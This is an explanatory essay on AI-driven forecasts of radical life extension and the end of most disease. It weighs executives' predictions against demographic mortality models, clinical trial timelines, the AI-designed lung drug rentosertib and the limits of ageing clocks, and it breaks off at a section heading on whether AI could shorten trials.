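# Radical life extension and the end of most disease after advanced AI: access, population and ethics

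## The scenario and the terms it uses

Radical life extension means lengthening human life well beyond today's longest lifespans by slowing or reversing ageing. Since 2024 the heads of several leading AI companies have used it to argue publicly for AI, usually alongside a broader promise that AI will let medicine cure or prevent most diseases within years rather than generations. Nobody has yet shown that medicine can greatly slow human ageing. Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, found that scientists still cannot say convincingly whether it can substantially extend life. Even so, in March 2026 the US research agency ARPA-H committed $144 million to developing biomarkers of ageing and testing drugs against it.

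### The predictions

The fullest version of the forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, October 2024) sketches a world with powerful AI in which everything goes right. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that last days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once. He guesses that once such a system exists, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, effective cures for genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150.

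Amodei's argument focuses on discoveries rather than drugs. A small number of tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology, and perhaps one appears each year. Amodei thinks more talent could multiply that rate by ten or more. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. He does not predict a hundredfold increase, because cells grow at their own pace and some experiments have to fail before anyone can design the next.

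Clinical trials are an obvious obstacle to rapid progress, but Amodei argues in the essay that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to show it, whereas the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months. He concludes that about a year per drug is realistic. The vaccines are a favourable example, though, because volunteers in a pandemic meet the virus within weeks. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait for the untreated group to fall ill, and although a more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients, it does not shorten that wait. Amodei acknowledges this problem for ageing, which "plays out over decades", and hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will shorten the wait.

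The doubling of lifespan has weaker support than the rest. Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 over the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". He adds that some drugs already raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. But a large part of the twentieth-century gain came from saving infants and children, who then lived to ages people already reached. A second doubling would have to come almost entirely from people living past 75, to ages that hardly anyone or no one has ever reached. He says that his list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

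Amodei has since repeated the part about disease, with more confidence. On 23 September 2026, after Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new means of gene editing, he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The Chinese outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian News, 2026) reported that he made this conditional on AI entering every stage of biomedical research and development, and that he admitted the goal sounds hard to reach. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In 2024 he had made a much weaker claim about heart disease, listing it among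 the ailments for which he expected improved treatment. His deadline has hardly changed, since the essay's faster timeline ran to somewhere between 2031 and 2036.

Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called the investor version impossible. The share sale is another reason for caution. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies which talk at length about benefits "can come off like propagandists", and a share sale is especially likely to invite that suspicion. He was more guarded after the listing. On 20 November, Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quoted him as saying, "At this point, all we have are early results," and adding that experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

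Other technology leaders have made similar claims. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of an "end of disease" within the next decade, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at a *Wall Street Journal* technology event in November 2026, where he talked of "death becoming a choice" and added, "All of this is possible." TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* also quotes his timetable of 12 to 18 months for "significant strides" in biology and the curing of diseases, but he gave no date for optional death.

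The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects medicine to reach *longevity escape velocity* around 2032, which means progress fast enough that remaining life expectancy does not fall as a person gets older. A woman who could expect 25 more years at 60 could still expect at least 25 more at 61. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, notes that this is not Kurzweil's first ambitious timetable, and that most of the laboratory work behind such hopes is still limited to cells, animals or preliminary human studies.

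Alex Zhavoronkov is a notable sceptic because he has much to gain if he is wrong. He founded Insilico, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, and has spent much of his career on ageing. In September 2026, before Amodei's and Brockman's latest remarks, he dismissed the idea that AI has brought a doubled lifespan close as "absolute nonsense". "You cannot buy one year of life with a drug," he told Negrin Ochoa (2026), in *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*. That is a fair account of the record for healthy people who want to age more slowly, but it is too strong if taken literally, since plenty of drugs keep sick people alive for longer, including the cancer drugs that Amodei finds disappointing. Zhavoronkov does think that, on the most optimistic view, reversing a person's biological age may become possible in about a decade. He says it would take ten years to prove that his own company's lung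 drug works against ageing.

### Cures, eradication and slower ageing

People discussing this subject tend to conflate three possible achievements: treating most diseases, eradicating infections through public health campaigns, and slowing or reversing ageing itself. Any of these could happen without the other two.

Treatment can control a disease without eliminating it or stopping ageing. Antiretroviral drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a chronic one, but tens of millions of people still carry the virus, and patients who take the drugs still grow old. If doctors could treat every known disease equally well, people would still catch infections, and ageing would still cause one illness after another.

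By contrast, health workers eradicated smallpox by vaccinating people and tracing outbreaks, without ever having a good cure for those already ill. The disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to a figure OpenAI cites in a document on medical progress. Ending it had no effect on ageing. Amodei's essay forecasts "reliable prevention and treatment" for infectious disease rather than eradication, so most of the microbes could remain in circulation.

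A drug that slowed ageing would postpone cancer, heart disease and dementia together, because the risk of each rises with age. It could do so before anyone had learned to cure any of them. If a 90-year-old with the body of a 60-year-old developed pancreatic cancer, their odds would be much the same as a 60-year-old patient's are now. Malaria would still kill small children. In Gefen's account, Kurzweil accepts this limit and forecasts that people will still die of accidents, violence and infections.

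So evidence for one of these achievements is only weak evidence for the others. A run of excellent cancer drugs would make the claims in Amodei's investor video more credible, but would barely change the evidence on whether people could live to 150.

### Measuring length of life

The basic quantity is the *mortality hazard*, the chance of dying per year at a given age. If 1 in 1,000 people aged 35 die before they turn 36, the hazard at 35 is 0.1 percent. Ageing appears in the statistics as a steep rise in this hazard through adulthood.

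*Negligible senescence* is a state in which the mortality hazard, or yearly risk of death, does not rise with age. People in that state would still die, but their risk would be the same at 90 as at 20. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that most people might one day live to 1,200 or 1,400 with the health of a 20-year-old, the Russian outlet Вести.ru (Vesti, 2026) reported in November 2026. Lifespans that long would require no biological advance beyond the end of ageing. If the yearly risk of death stayed permanently at 1 in 1,400, people of any age would live another 1,400 years on average.

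*Period life expectancy* is the average age at which people born today would die if death rates at every age stayed at today's levels. It does not account for future changes in death rates. If it is 80 in a country and death rates later fall, babies born there today will on average live past 80. A treatment for ageing due next year would not change this year's figure. *Remaining life expectancy* is the average number of more years people of a given age can expect to live. Where life expectancy at birth is 73, a man who has reached 73 can still expect to live roughly another decade, because the average at birth includes everyone who died young.

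None of these measures shows how healthy people are. *Healthspan* is the number of years a person lives in good health. A woman who stays well until disabling dementia sets in at 75, and who dies at 85, has a healthspan of 75 years. Either lifespan or healthspan can change without the other. A treatment that kept her alive to 95 but had no effect on the dementia would add ten years to her lifespan without changing her healthspan.

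*Eradication* of an infection means permanently reducing it to zero cases worldwide, so that control measures can stop. Countries gave up routine smallpox vaccination after the disease disappeared. *Elimination* means reducing an infection to zero cases in one region, with continued measures to keep it out. The Americas eliminated wild polio in the early 1990s but still vaccinate children against it because travellers can bring the virus back from places where it survives.

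### Where the world stands now

About 170,000 people die each day, or some 62 million a year, and global life expectancy is roughly 73 years. According to OpenAI, cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases account for 74 percent of deaths, or around 126,000 a day. Infections, injuries and complications of birth and early infancy make up most of the rest.

The 74 percent figure is the closest convenient measure of the share of deaths caused by ageing, but it is rough. It overcounts by including children with leukaemia and adults who die young of inherited heart conditions, whom a drug against ageing would not help. It also undercounts by leaving out very old people who die of pneumonia or after a fall, mainly because their age kept them from recovering. On any reasonable count, most people who die today die of something that would have been much less likely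 to kill them at 30.

A benefit of that size explains why the predictions attract so much interest, even from people who doubt the dates. Achieving it depends partly on how many diseases can be cured, since a patient cured of one can still die of another, and partly on how long it takes to prove that a drug works. It is also unclear who would get the treatments. Amodei names widespread access as one of the challenges that would replace today's, but he says little in his chapter on biology about who would pay. If few people died of old age, the population's size and politics would change, and perhaps also how often power and property change hands. Philosophers disagree about whether a life of several centuries would be good for the person living it, and about whether it would be fair for only some people to have one.

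The hardest question is how much risk to accept to get these cures sooner. The people who promise them also say that the AI they are building could be catastrophic, and Amodei calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. If AI could prevent even a tenth of today's deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. But carelessness to gain a year could put everyone's life at risk.

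## Curing diseases and slowing ageing: how each changes the length of life

An adult's chance of dying within the year doubles about every eight years. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this exponential rise in 1825. Researchers no longer treat it as a universal law, because some other species and very old people follow different patterns (Kirkwood, 2015, *Deciphering death*). But it fits most of human adulthood well, and it explains why curing diseases and slowing ageing have such different effects on the length of life.

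### The Gompertz law

The law gives the mortality hazard at age x as

h(x) = a·e^(bx)

where a sets the overall level of risk and b sets how steeply the risk climbs with age. The hazard doubles every ln(2)/b years. A typical value of b is 0.087, which makes the doubling time eight years, the same figure that *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* puts a at 0.000058 and b at 0.085. With those values the hazard is about 0.17 percent a year at 40, 1 percent at 60 and 5 percent at 80.

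Suppose medicine divides the hazard at every adult age by some number k. The new hazard is

a·e^(bx)/k = a·e^(b(x − ln(k)/b))

which is the old hazard of someone ln(k)/b years younger. The whole curve moves to the right by that many years, and the average age at death rises by nearly as much. Halving every hazard therefore adds about 8 years, and dividing every hazard by ten adds about 26. Adding 70 years, which is roughly what Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan requires, takes a cut of about 400-fold.

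Cures alone could not cut the risk of death 400-fold. Dividing an 80-year-old's 5 percent annual risk by 400 gives 0.013 percent, about a fifth of the risk for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today. To reach that level, people would have to be nearly free of accidents as well as disease.

The formula also tends to overstate the gains from real progress, which has not cut the hazard equally at all ages. In *Compensation Effect of Mortality* (2019), Gavrilova and Gavrilov analysed United Nations life tables for 241 countries and regions. They found that where adult mortality starts lower, the hazard usually rises more steeply with age, so the curves for different populations converge at about age 95. The more steeply the hazard rises, the fewer years each halving adds. In *Biodemography of human ageing* (2010), the demographer James Vaupel calculated that halving the yearly chance of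 death after age 50 would raise Swedish women's expected age at death from 84 to 90. This gain of six years, rather than eight, corresponds to a b of about 0.11.

### What curing one disease adds

If a disease causes a fraction f of deaths at every adult age, curing it multiplies every hazard by 1 − f and adds ln(1/(1 − f))/b years of life. By this formula, curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths adds 3.3 years, and curing one that causes 30 percent adds 4.1.

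Death records give similar estimates. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* estimates that ending heart disease would have added almost 4 years to American life expectancy at birth, and ending cancer more than 3. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* estimates that eliminating cancer in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women. The 95 percent fall in cancer deaths that Amodei forecasts would, by itself, lengthen the average life by about three years.

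The gains are small because most of the people saved are already old. A man cured of cancer at 78 still has a 78-year-old's chance of dying of something else, and by 86 that chance has doubled. The average gain also includes people who would not have died of cancer. If a quarter of people would otherwise die of it, an average gain of 3.3 years means those people gain about 13 years each.

Curing several diseases together adds more years of life than the sum of curing each alone, because fewer of the people saved from one disease soon die of another. For example, ending two diseases that cause 25 and 30 percent of deaths adds about 9 years, while the separate gains add up to 7.4. Even so, the total falls far short of doubling the lifespan. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, S. Jay Olshansky reports that curing all fatal diseases would bring life expectancy at birth to about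 90. He attributes this limit to ageing, the gradual wearing out of the body, and warns that treating diseases one at a time without slowing ageing will leave more survivors frail and disabled.

How much curing all disease would lengthen life depends on what counts as a disease. If the term included frailty and every age-related organ failure, curing all disease would amount to ending ageing, and the gain would be enormous.

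### If the hazard rose more slowly, or stopped rising

Slowing ageing lowers b, the steepness of the curve. For the same Swedish women, Vaupel calculated that halving the rate of ageing after 50 would raise the expected age at death to 118, compared with 90 for halving the hazards. His figure equals 50 plus twice the 34 years these women could already expect, as though each year of ageing took two. A stricter version leaves the hazard at 50 unchanged and makes it double half as often. The Gompertz formula then gives about 106, a gain of 22 years, compared with six from halving the hazards.

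Stopping the rise in hazard altogether has a far larger effect. If the hazard stays at a constant m per year, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and the average remaining life is 1/m. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a hazard of 0.07 percent a year, which gives his average of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). His range for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries is 0.05 to 0.08 percent, which gives averages of 2,000 to 1,250 years.

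Few people would die near that average. At a constant 0.07 percent annual risk of death, a tenth of the population would be dead within 150 years and half within 990, while another tenth would live past 3,300. Today, most people in rich countries die within a span of a few decades in old age.

The result is also very sensitive to the age at which the hazard stops rising. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, used Swiss data to calculate the median lifespan if the hazard were frozen at different ages. It was 1,759 years with the hazard of a 30-year-old and 10,395 years with that of an 8-year-old, the safest age. With the hazard of a 110-year-old, the median was one more year. The hazard may already stop rising at about that age. Vaupel reports that among people whose ages researchers have verified, the yearly chance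 of death stays at about 50 percent from 110 to 114, which is so high that the plateau adds little to their lives.

Bostrom notes that most deaths between 20 and 25 have external causes, so people who stayed biologically 20 would die mainly of accidents, violence and suicide. Safety would then matter much more than it does now. Halving the yearly risk of death today adds about eight years to the average life, but it would add 1,400 years in a population that did not age. An extra 1-in-1,000 chance each year of dying in a war or pandemic would cut that population's average lifespan from 1,400 years to under 600.

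Bostrom calls his estimate conservative because superintelligent AI might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. That is reasonable if the world stays as peaceful as rich countries have recently been, but death rates from a few calm years do not reliably predict how many people will die in wars and disasters over the next 14 centuries.

Wild animals provide weaker evidence that ageing can be slowed than people often suppose. Biologists have reported negligible senescence in many of them, but Xia and Møller argue in *An explanation for negligible senescence in animals* that these reports often rest on incomplete records. When researchers recover few of the animals that die, they underestimate how much mortality rises with age.

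### Longevity escape velocity

Medicine could also hold a person's hazard steady by improving fast enough to offset each year of ageing. Suppose the hazard at every age falls by a fraction r each year. A person whose hazard is h₀ today will, after t years, have aged enough to multiply it by e^(bt), while progress will have multiplied it by e^(−rt). The person's own hazard is then

h₀·e^((b − r)t)

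If r is smaller than b, the hazard keeps rising, but more slowly. When r reaches b, near 9 percent a year, the hazard stops rising and remaining life expectancy stops falling. If r exceeds b, the hazard falls each year. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey called this threshold "actuarial escape velocity" and put it at about 10 percent a year.

Progress has been much slower than this. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) examined 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. The probability of dying between the ages of 75 and 84 fell by an average of 1.4 percent a year for men and 1.6 percent for women. Under the Gompertz formula, life expectancy rises by r/b years per year, so an annual fall of 1.5 percent adds about two months a year. Escape velocity requires mortality to fall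 five or six times as fast. Kurzweil's date of 2032 leaves about six years to reach that rate.

Medicine would also have to keep up that pace. If hazards fell by 8.7 percent a year for 70 years, the total reduction would be about 440-fold, the same as a 150-year lifespan requires, and accidents would again be an obstacle. De Grey proposes repairing seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage, since he does not expect ordinary cures to achieve this reduction. The first therapies might lengthen healthy life by 30 percent, giving their users about 20 more years in which researchers could develop better ones.

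Anyone who lives until the threshold is reached keeps the yearly risk of death they have at that time, so the young benefit far more. The table uses the Gompertz figures for American men, assuming that progress then continues at exactly the threshold rate.

| Age at the threshold | Hazard per year | Average further years without progress | Average further years at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
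| 40 | 0.17% | 40 | 575 |
| 60 | 0.95% | 23 | 105 |
| 80 | 5.2% | 10 | 19 |

The 80-year-old has stopped ageing in the statistical sense, because his risk of dying no longer rises, but that risk is still 5 percent a year. Half of such men would die within about 13 years. Around 35 percent would reach 100, compared with 6 percent if progress stopped, and only about 1 in 40 would reach 150. In 2004, de Grey similarly expected that people who got the first therapies only just in time would live 20 to 30 years longer than their parents. He thought that if death rates kept falling by 10 percent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

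An 80-year-old man could do better in two ways. A treatment that lowered his hazard to that of a 60-year-old would raise his average further life at the threshold from 19 years to 105. Alternatively, progress could exceed the threshold. If hazards fell by 17 percent a year, twice the required rate, his own hazard would halve every eight years, and he would have about a 54 percent chance of never dying of ageing, though he could still die in an accident.

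### The dispute over limits

In 1990 Olshansky and his colleagues predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85 years. They revisited the question in an October 2024 *Nature Aging* paper on the "implausibility of radical life extension" this century. The paper covered ten long-lived populations, and Olshansky says it shows "definitively" that the period of rapid increases is over. Gains had slowed in the countries he would have expected to benefit first from new medicine.

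Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis, demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, replied in the same journal with *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*. They accepted that further progress would be difficult but pointed to groups within countries that were doing better than the national averages.

The European data of Bonnet and colleagues support both sides. Across all regions, yearly gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 in 2018–2019. Gains held up much better in the longest-lived tenth of regions, at about 75 days a year for men and 45 for women in the 2010s. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that life expectancy has not reached its limit. However, they reselected the top tenth each year, and gains have slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s. Western inner London rose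 from 132nd to first place for men between 2005 and 2019, which may partly reflect who could afford to live there.

Gains in life expectancy can slow without old people approaching a biological ceiling. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries and used six methods to forecast mortality over the rest of their lives. In the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year between 1900 and 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast rise is 0.22 to 0.29 years. In Switzerland, where the paper analysed the slowdown by age, children under five accounted for 54 percent of it and people over 60 for only 5 percent. Most of the child deaths that medicine could prevent were already being prevented,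 so future gains will have to come mainly from older people. The slowdown persisted even when Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast rate of improvement at every age.

These studies describe what happens when medicine treats diseases but does not slow ageing. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, made this point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Nobody tried to slow ageing across a population during the years Olshansky studied, so the records cannot show whether it is possible. Olshansky largely agrees. His paper's conclusion applies "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed", and he considers ageing "inherently modifiable". The two differ mostly in emphasis. Mair worries that funders will read the paper as proof that ambitious research is hopeless.

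Evidence about the rate of ageing bears more directly on whether such treatments could work. Vaupel found that 80-year-olds were dying at the rate 70-year-olds once did, but that death rates still rose as fast with age. People were reaching old age in better health and then deteriorating as fast as before. *The long lives of primates and the ‘invariant rate of ageing’ hypothesis* compares 39 sets of data on humans and other primates. Within each genus, the rate of ageing varied far less than the other components of mortality, which suggests that biology limits how much human ageing can be slowed.

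The primate findings give good reason to doubt that better living conditions or ordinary medicine will slow ageing. They are weaker evidence against drugs or gene therapies that act on ageing directly, since none of these primates had received one. The rate of ageing can change in laboratory animals. Mair notes that worms, flies and mice live longer on restricted diets and develop diseases of old age later. But de Grey argues that longer-lived species gain proportionally less from such diets, perhaps only about as many extra years as short-lived ones, so a human might gain only a few years.

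Some researchers try to estimate a limit to lifespan from biology instead of past death rates. Efimov and colleagues imagined a treatment that removed every cause of ageing except somatic mutations, the DNA errors that build up in the body's cells. In their model, the heart and brain eventually fail because they lose cells that the body hardly replaces, while the liver can renew itself for thousands of years. Combining the organs gave a median lifespan of 146 to 194 years. The lower end is close to Amodei's 150, but reaching it would require medicine to eliminate every other cause of ageing. The limit would no longer hold if doctors could replace lost neurons and heart cells, which the researchers deliberately left out of the model.

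Andrew Steele makes the optimistic case in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (BBC Science Focus, 2026). A typical person in a rich country is about 40 and can expect roughly 40 more years, which is a long time for medicine to improve. Each cure only has to arrive before the disease it treats, so nobody needs them all at once. Steele imagines someone saved by the polio vaccine as a child in the 1950s, who later took statins and then lived long enough to get a new cancer treatment in the 2020s. He also cites recent successes, including a trial in which 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving cells grown from stem cells.

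These examples make steady progress against disease plausible, but they are weak evidence for escape velocity. The child of the 1950s benefited from the same kind of progress that now adds about two months to life expectancy each year. The evidence also falls well short of the title's claim, since people under 50 would need treatments that do not yet exist.

A person's remaining life expectancy depends heavily on when the threshold arrives. On the American figures, a man who reached it at 50 could expect about 250 more years. If it arrived 30 years later, when he was 80, and old-age mortality fell by 1.5 percent a year in the meantime, he could expect about 30.

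## From AI-designed drug to proven treatment

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from an idea to a pharmacy. AI has already shortened the search for a molecule, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) argues that it does little to speed up the next step, proving that the drug works in patients. This would be hardest for treatments for ageing, because the outcome that matters most takes decades to observe.

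### The steps, and where drugs fail

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then refine it through tests on cells and animals until they have a candidate worth trying in people. This takes the industry three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Formal safety tests in animals usually add about a year.

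Human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, patients take the drug, which provides the first real sign of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results and checks that the company can manufacture the drug reliably.

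The table shows how long each step takes and how many drugs pass it. The trial and review figures are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, by the American trade group BIO (2021). The last column follows rentosertib, a lung drug whose target and molecule both came from AI.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
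| Target to candidate | 3–5 years | no reliable count | about 18 months |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 78 healthy volunteers |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 71 patients, treated for 12 weeks |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 320 patients, results due December 2029 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | approval hoped for in September 2030 |

Together, the pass rates imply that only about 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, often because acting on the target does not help patients. Even a perfectly designed molecule would fail there if it targeted the wrong protein. Bloomberg's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) puts the average cost of taking a drug through all the trials at more than $1 billion, and OpenAI says development costs double roughly every nine years.

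Santoro (2026) argues that AI has transformed the search for molecules, but that this search was never the expensive or failure-prone part of making a medicine. That is fair so far, though AI could also prevent failures by choosing better targets. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate to 58 percent, twice as many of the drugs entering trials would reach patients, but none would arrive sooner. The first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reaches phase 3 only this year, so nobody yet knows whether they pass more often than other drugs.

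Computers can also design proteins that don't exist in nature. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* describes designs by the Nobel laureate David Baker that bind to pathogens or to the membranes of cancer cells. To test a design, scientists still have to buy DNA that encodes the protein, put it into living cells and collect the protein the cells make. The DNA for a large protein costs hundreds of dollars. Even then, a protein that binds its target in a dish may break down in the blood, provoke the immune system or have no effect on the disease.

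### Rentosertib as a lung drug

Zhavoronkov's company, Insilico, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs for no known reason. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and the standard drugs only slow the decline.

At the end of 2019, Insilico's software identified TNIK, an enzyme that existing drugs for the disease do not target. Generative AI then designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to naming a drug candidate. The molecule reduced scarring in several organs in animals, and healthy volunteers tolerated it in phase 1.

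In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) then tested the drug in a phase 2a trial, a small early study in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people at 21 Chinese sites to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. They mainly wanted to check safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). The average change on placebo was −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6).

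The result is promising because doctors consider a change of about 80 ml large enough to matter to a patient, but each group had only about 18 people. If the two averages are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between them runs from just below zero to around 245 ml, so chance could still explain the difference. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, four of them while also taking nintedanib, a standard drug for the disease.

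Insilico dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial in September 2026. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes a conventional trial in which 320 patients over 40 take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks at about 50 sites. Once a candidate is chosen, Zhavoronkov said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Insilico plans to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years after its software chose the target.

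Recruitment takes 26 months of the phase 3 schedule, more than twice as long as each patient's treatment. Opening more sites might therefore save a year or more without any scientific advance. But even if every patient enrolled on the same day, treatment, analysis and review would still take 22 months on Insilico's timetable.

### Why a longer life is harder to prove than a cure

Testing a longevity drug takes longer than testing an antibiotic, for which researchers can count recoveries within weeks. They have to count deaths instead, and these are infrequent even among 70-year-olds. According to the Gompertz figures for American men, a 70-year-old has a 2.2 percent risk of dying within the year and will live about 15 more years on average.

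Two hypothetical drugs would each raise those 15 years to 21. The first repairs enough damage to immediately halve the man's risk of death. The second leaves his present risk unchanged but slows his ageing, so that the risk takes twice as long to double. A five-year trial of the repair drug would need about 700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. The same trial of the drug that slows ageing would need about 20,000 people, or about 2,100 if it ran for ten years.

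The difference arises because slower ageing takes time to affect the death rate. After one year on the second drug, a man's yearly risk of death would be only 4 percent lower than without it, and after five years it would be 19 percent lower. A one-year trial would almost certainly fail to detect even a halving of the rate of ageing.

Slow trials also discourage companies from developing drugs. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7 percent of the drugs' phase 3 trials succeed. But only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. A longevity drug would face similar costs without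 such a reliable animal test.

### Ageing clocks

Researchers therefore want a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that changes early and reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Doctors use blood pressure this way because lowering it reduces strokes. For ageing, the leading candidates are ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from blood proteins or from chemical marks on DNA. *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases* (Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a clock built from blood proteins.

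A measurement can predict death without causing it, so changing it may not help people live longer. Grey hair is a fair guide to age, for example, but dyeing it does not lengthen life. In the late 1980s, American researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those given a placebo.

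To validate an ageing clock, researchers need treatments that change how long people live, so that they can check whether the clock predicts the size of the change. No drug has yet been proved to extend healthy people's lives, so they have little to test the clocks against. Even with better evidence, the process can be slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than any scientific obstacle.

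Zhavoronkov (2026), in *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, applied six aging clocks to blood samples from 42 of the 71 patients in the rentosertib trial. Treated patients looked younger than those on placebo on all six clocks. The difference was largest at week four, when it was 2.7 to 3.5 years on clocks trained to estimate calendar age, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*.

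The evidence that the drug slows ageing is weak. Each group had only about ten patients, and the analysis left out anyone who quit the trial because of severe side effects. On some ageing clocks, patients' estimated age had begun to rise again by week 12. The lung disease also alters proteins in the blood, so healing the lungs could make a patient look younger even if the rest of the body aged as before.

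Zhavoronkov replied to reviewers that changes in the clocks were only weakly related to changes in lung function, which suggests a separate effect on ageing. But the weak relationship could also be evidence against the clocks. Those trained to predict death showed no effect in the group whose lungs improved most, even though better lungs should be one of the surest ways to live longer with a disease that kills most patients within a few years. He accepts that a definitive claim about ageing needs a study of people without the disease. Regulators do not approve drugs for lowering a person's protein age.

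### Trials that avoid waiting for deaths

One way around the problem is to win approval for a single disease of old age and look for wider effects afterwards. Zhavoronkov calls lung fibrosis a "gateway indication", and Insilico will collect protein data during phase 3 to see which other conditions the drug might treat. This gets a useful medicine to patients even if the hopes about ageing prove wrong. But the trial patients are already seriously ill, so the results may not apply to healthy people.

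Partial cellular reprogramming is taking the same route. Researchers briefly switch on genes that make cells more youthful, while trying to keep them the same type of cell. In January 2026 the FDA cleared Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin the first human trial, in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. This trial can test safety and may find signs of better vision, but it cannot show whether the technique would rejuvenate a whole body.

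A trial that counts illnesses as well as deaths can be smaller than one that counts only deaths, because illness is more common. The proposed American trial TAME would give about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 either metformin, an old diabetes drug, or a placebo, and record how soon they died or developed any of several major diseases of old age. A drug could do well in such a trial by preventing heart attacks alone, so researchers would have to check that it delayed several unrelated diseases. Success would show that people stayed healthy for longer, which is valuable in itself, but not necessarily that they would live longer.

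### Could AI shorten or replace trials?

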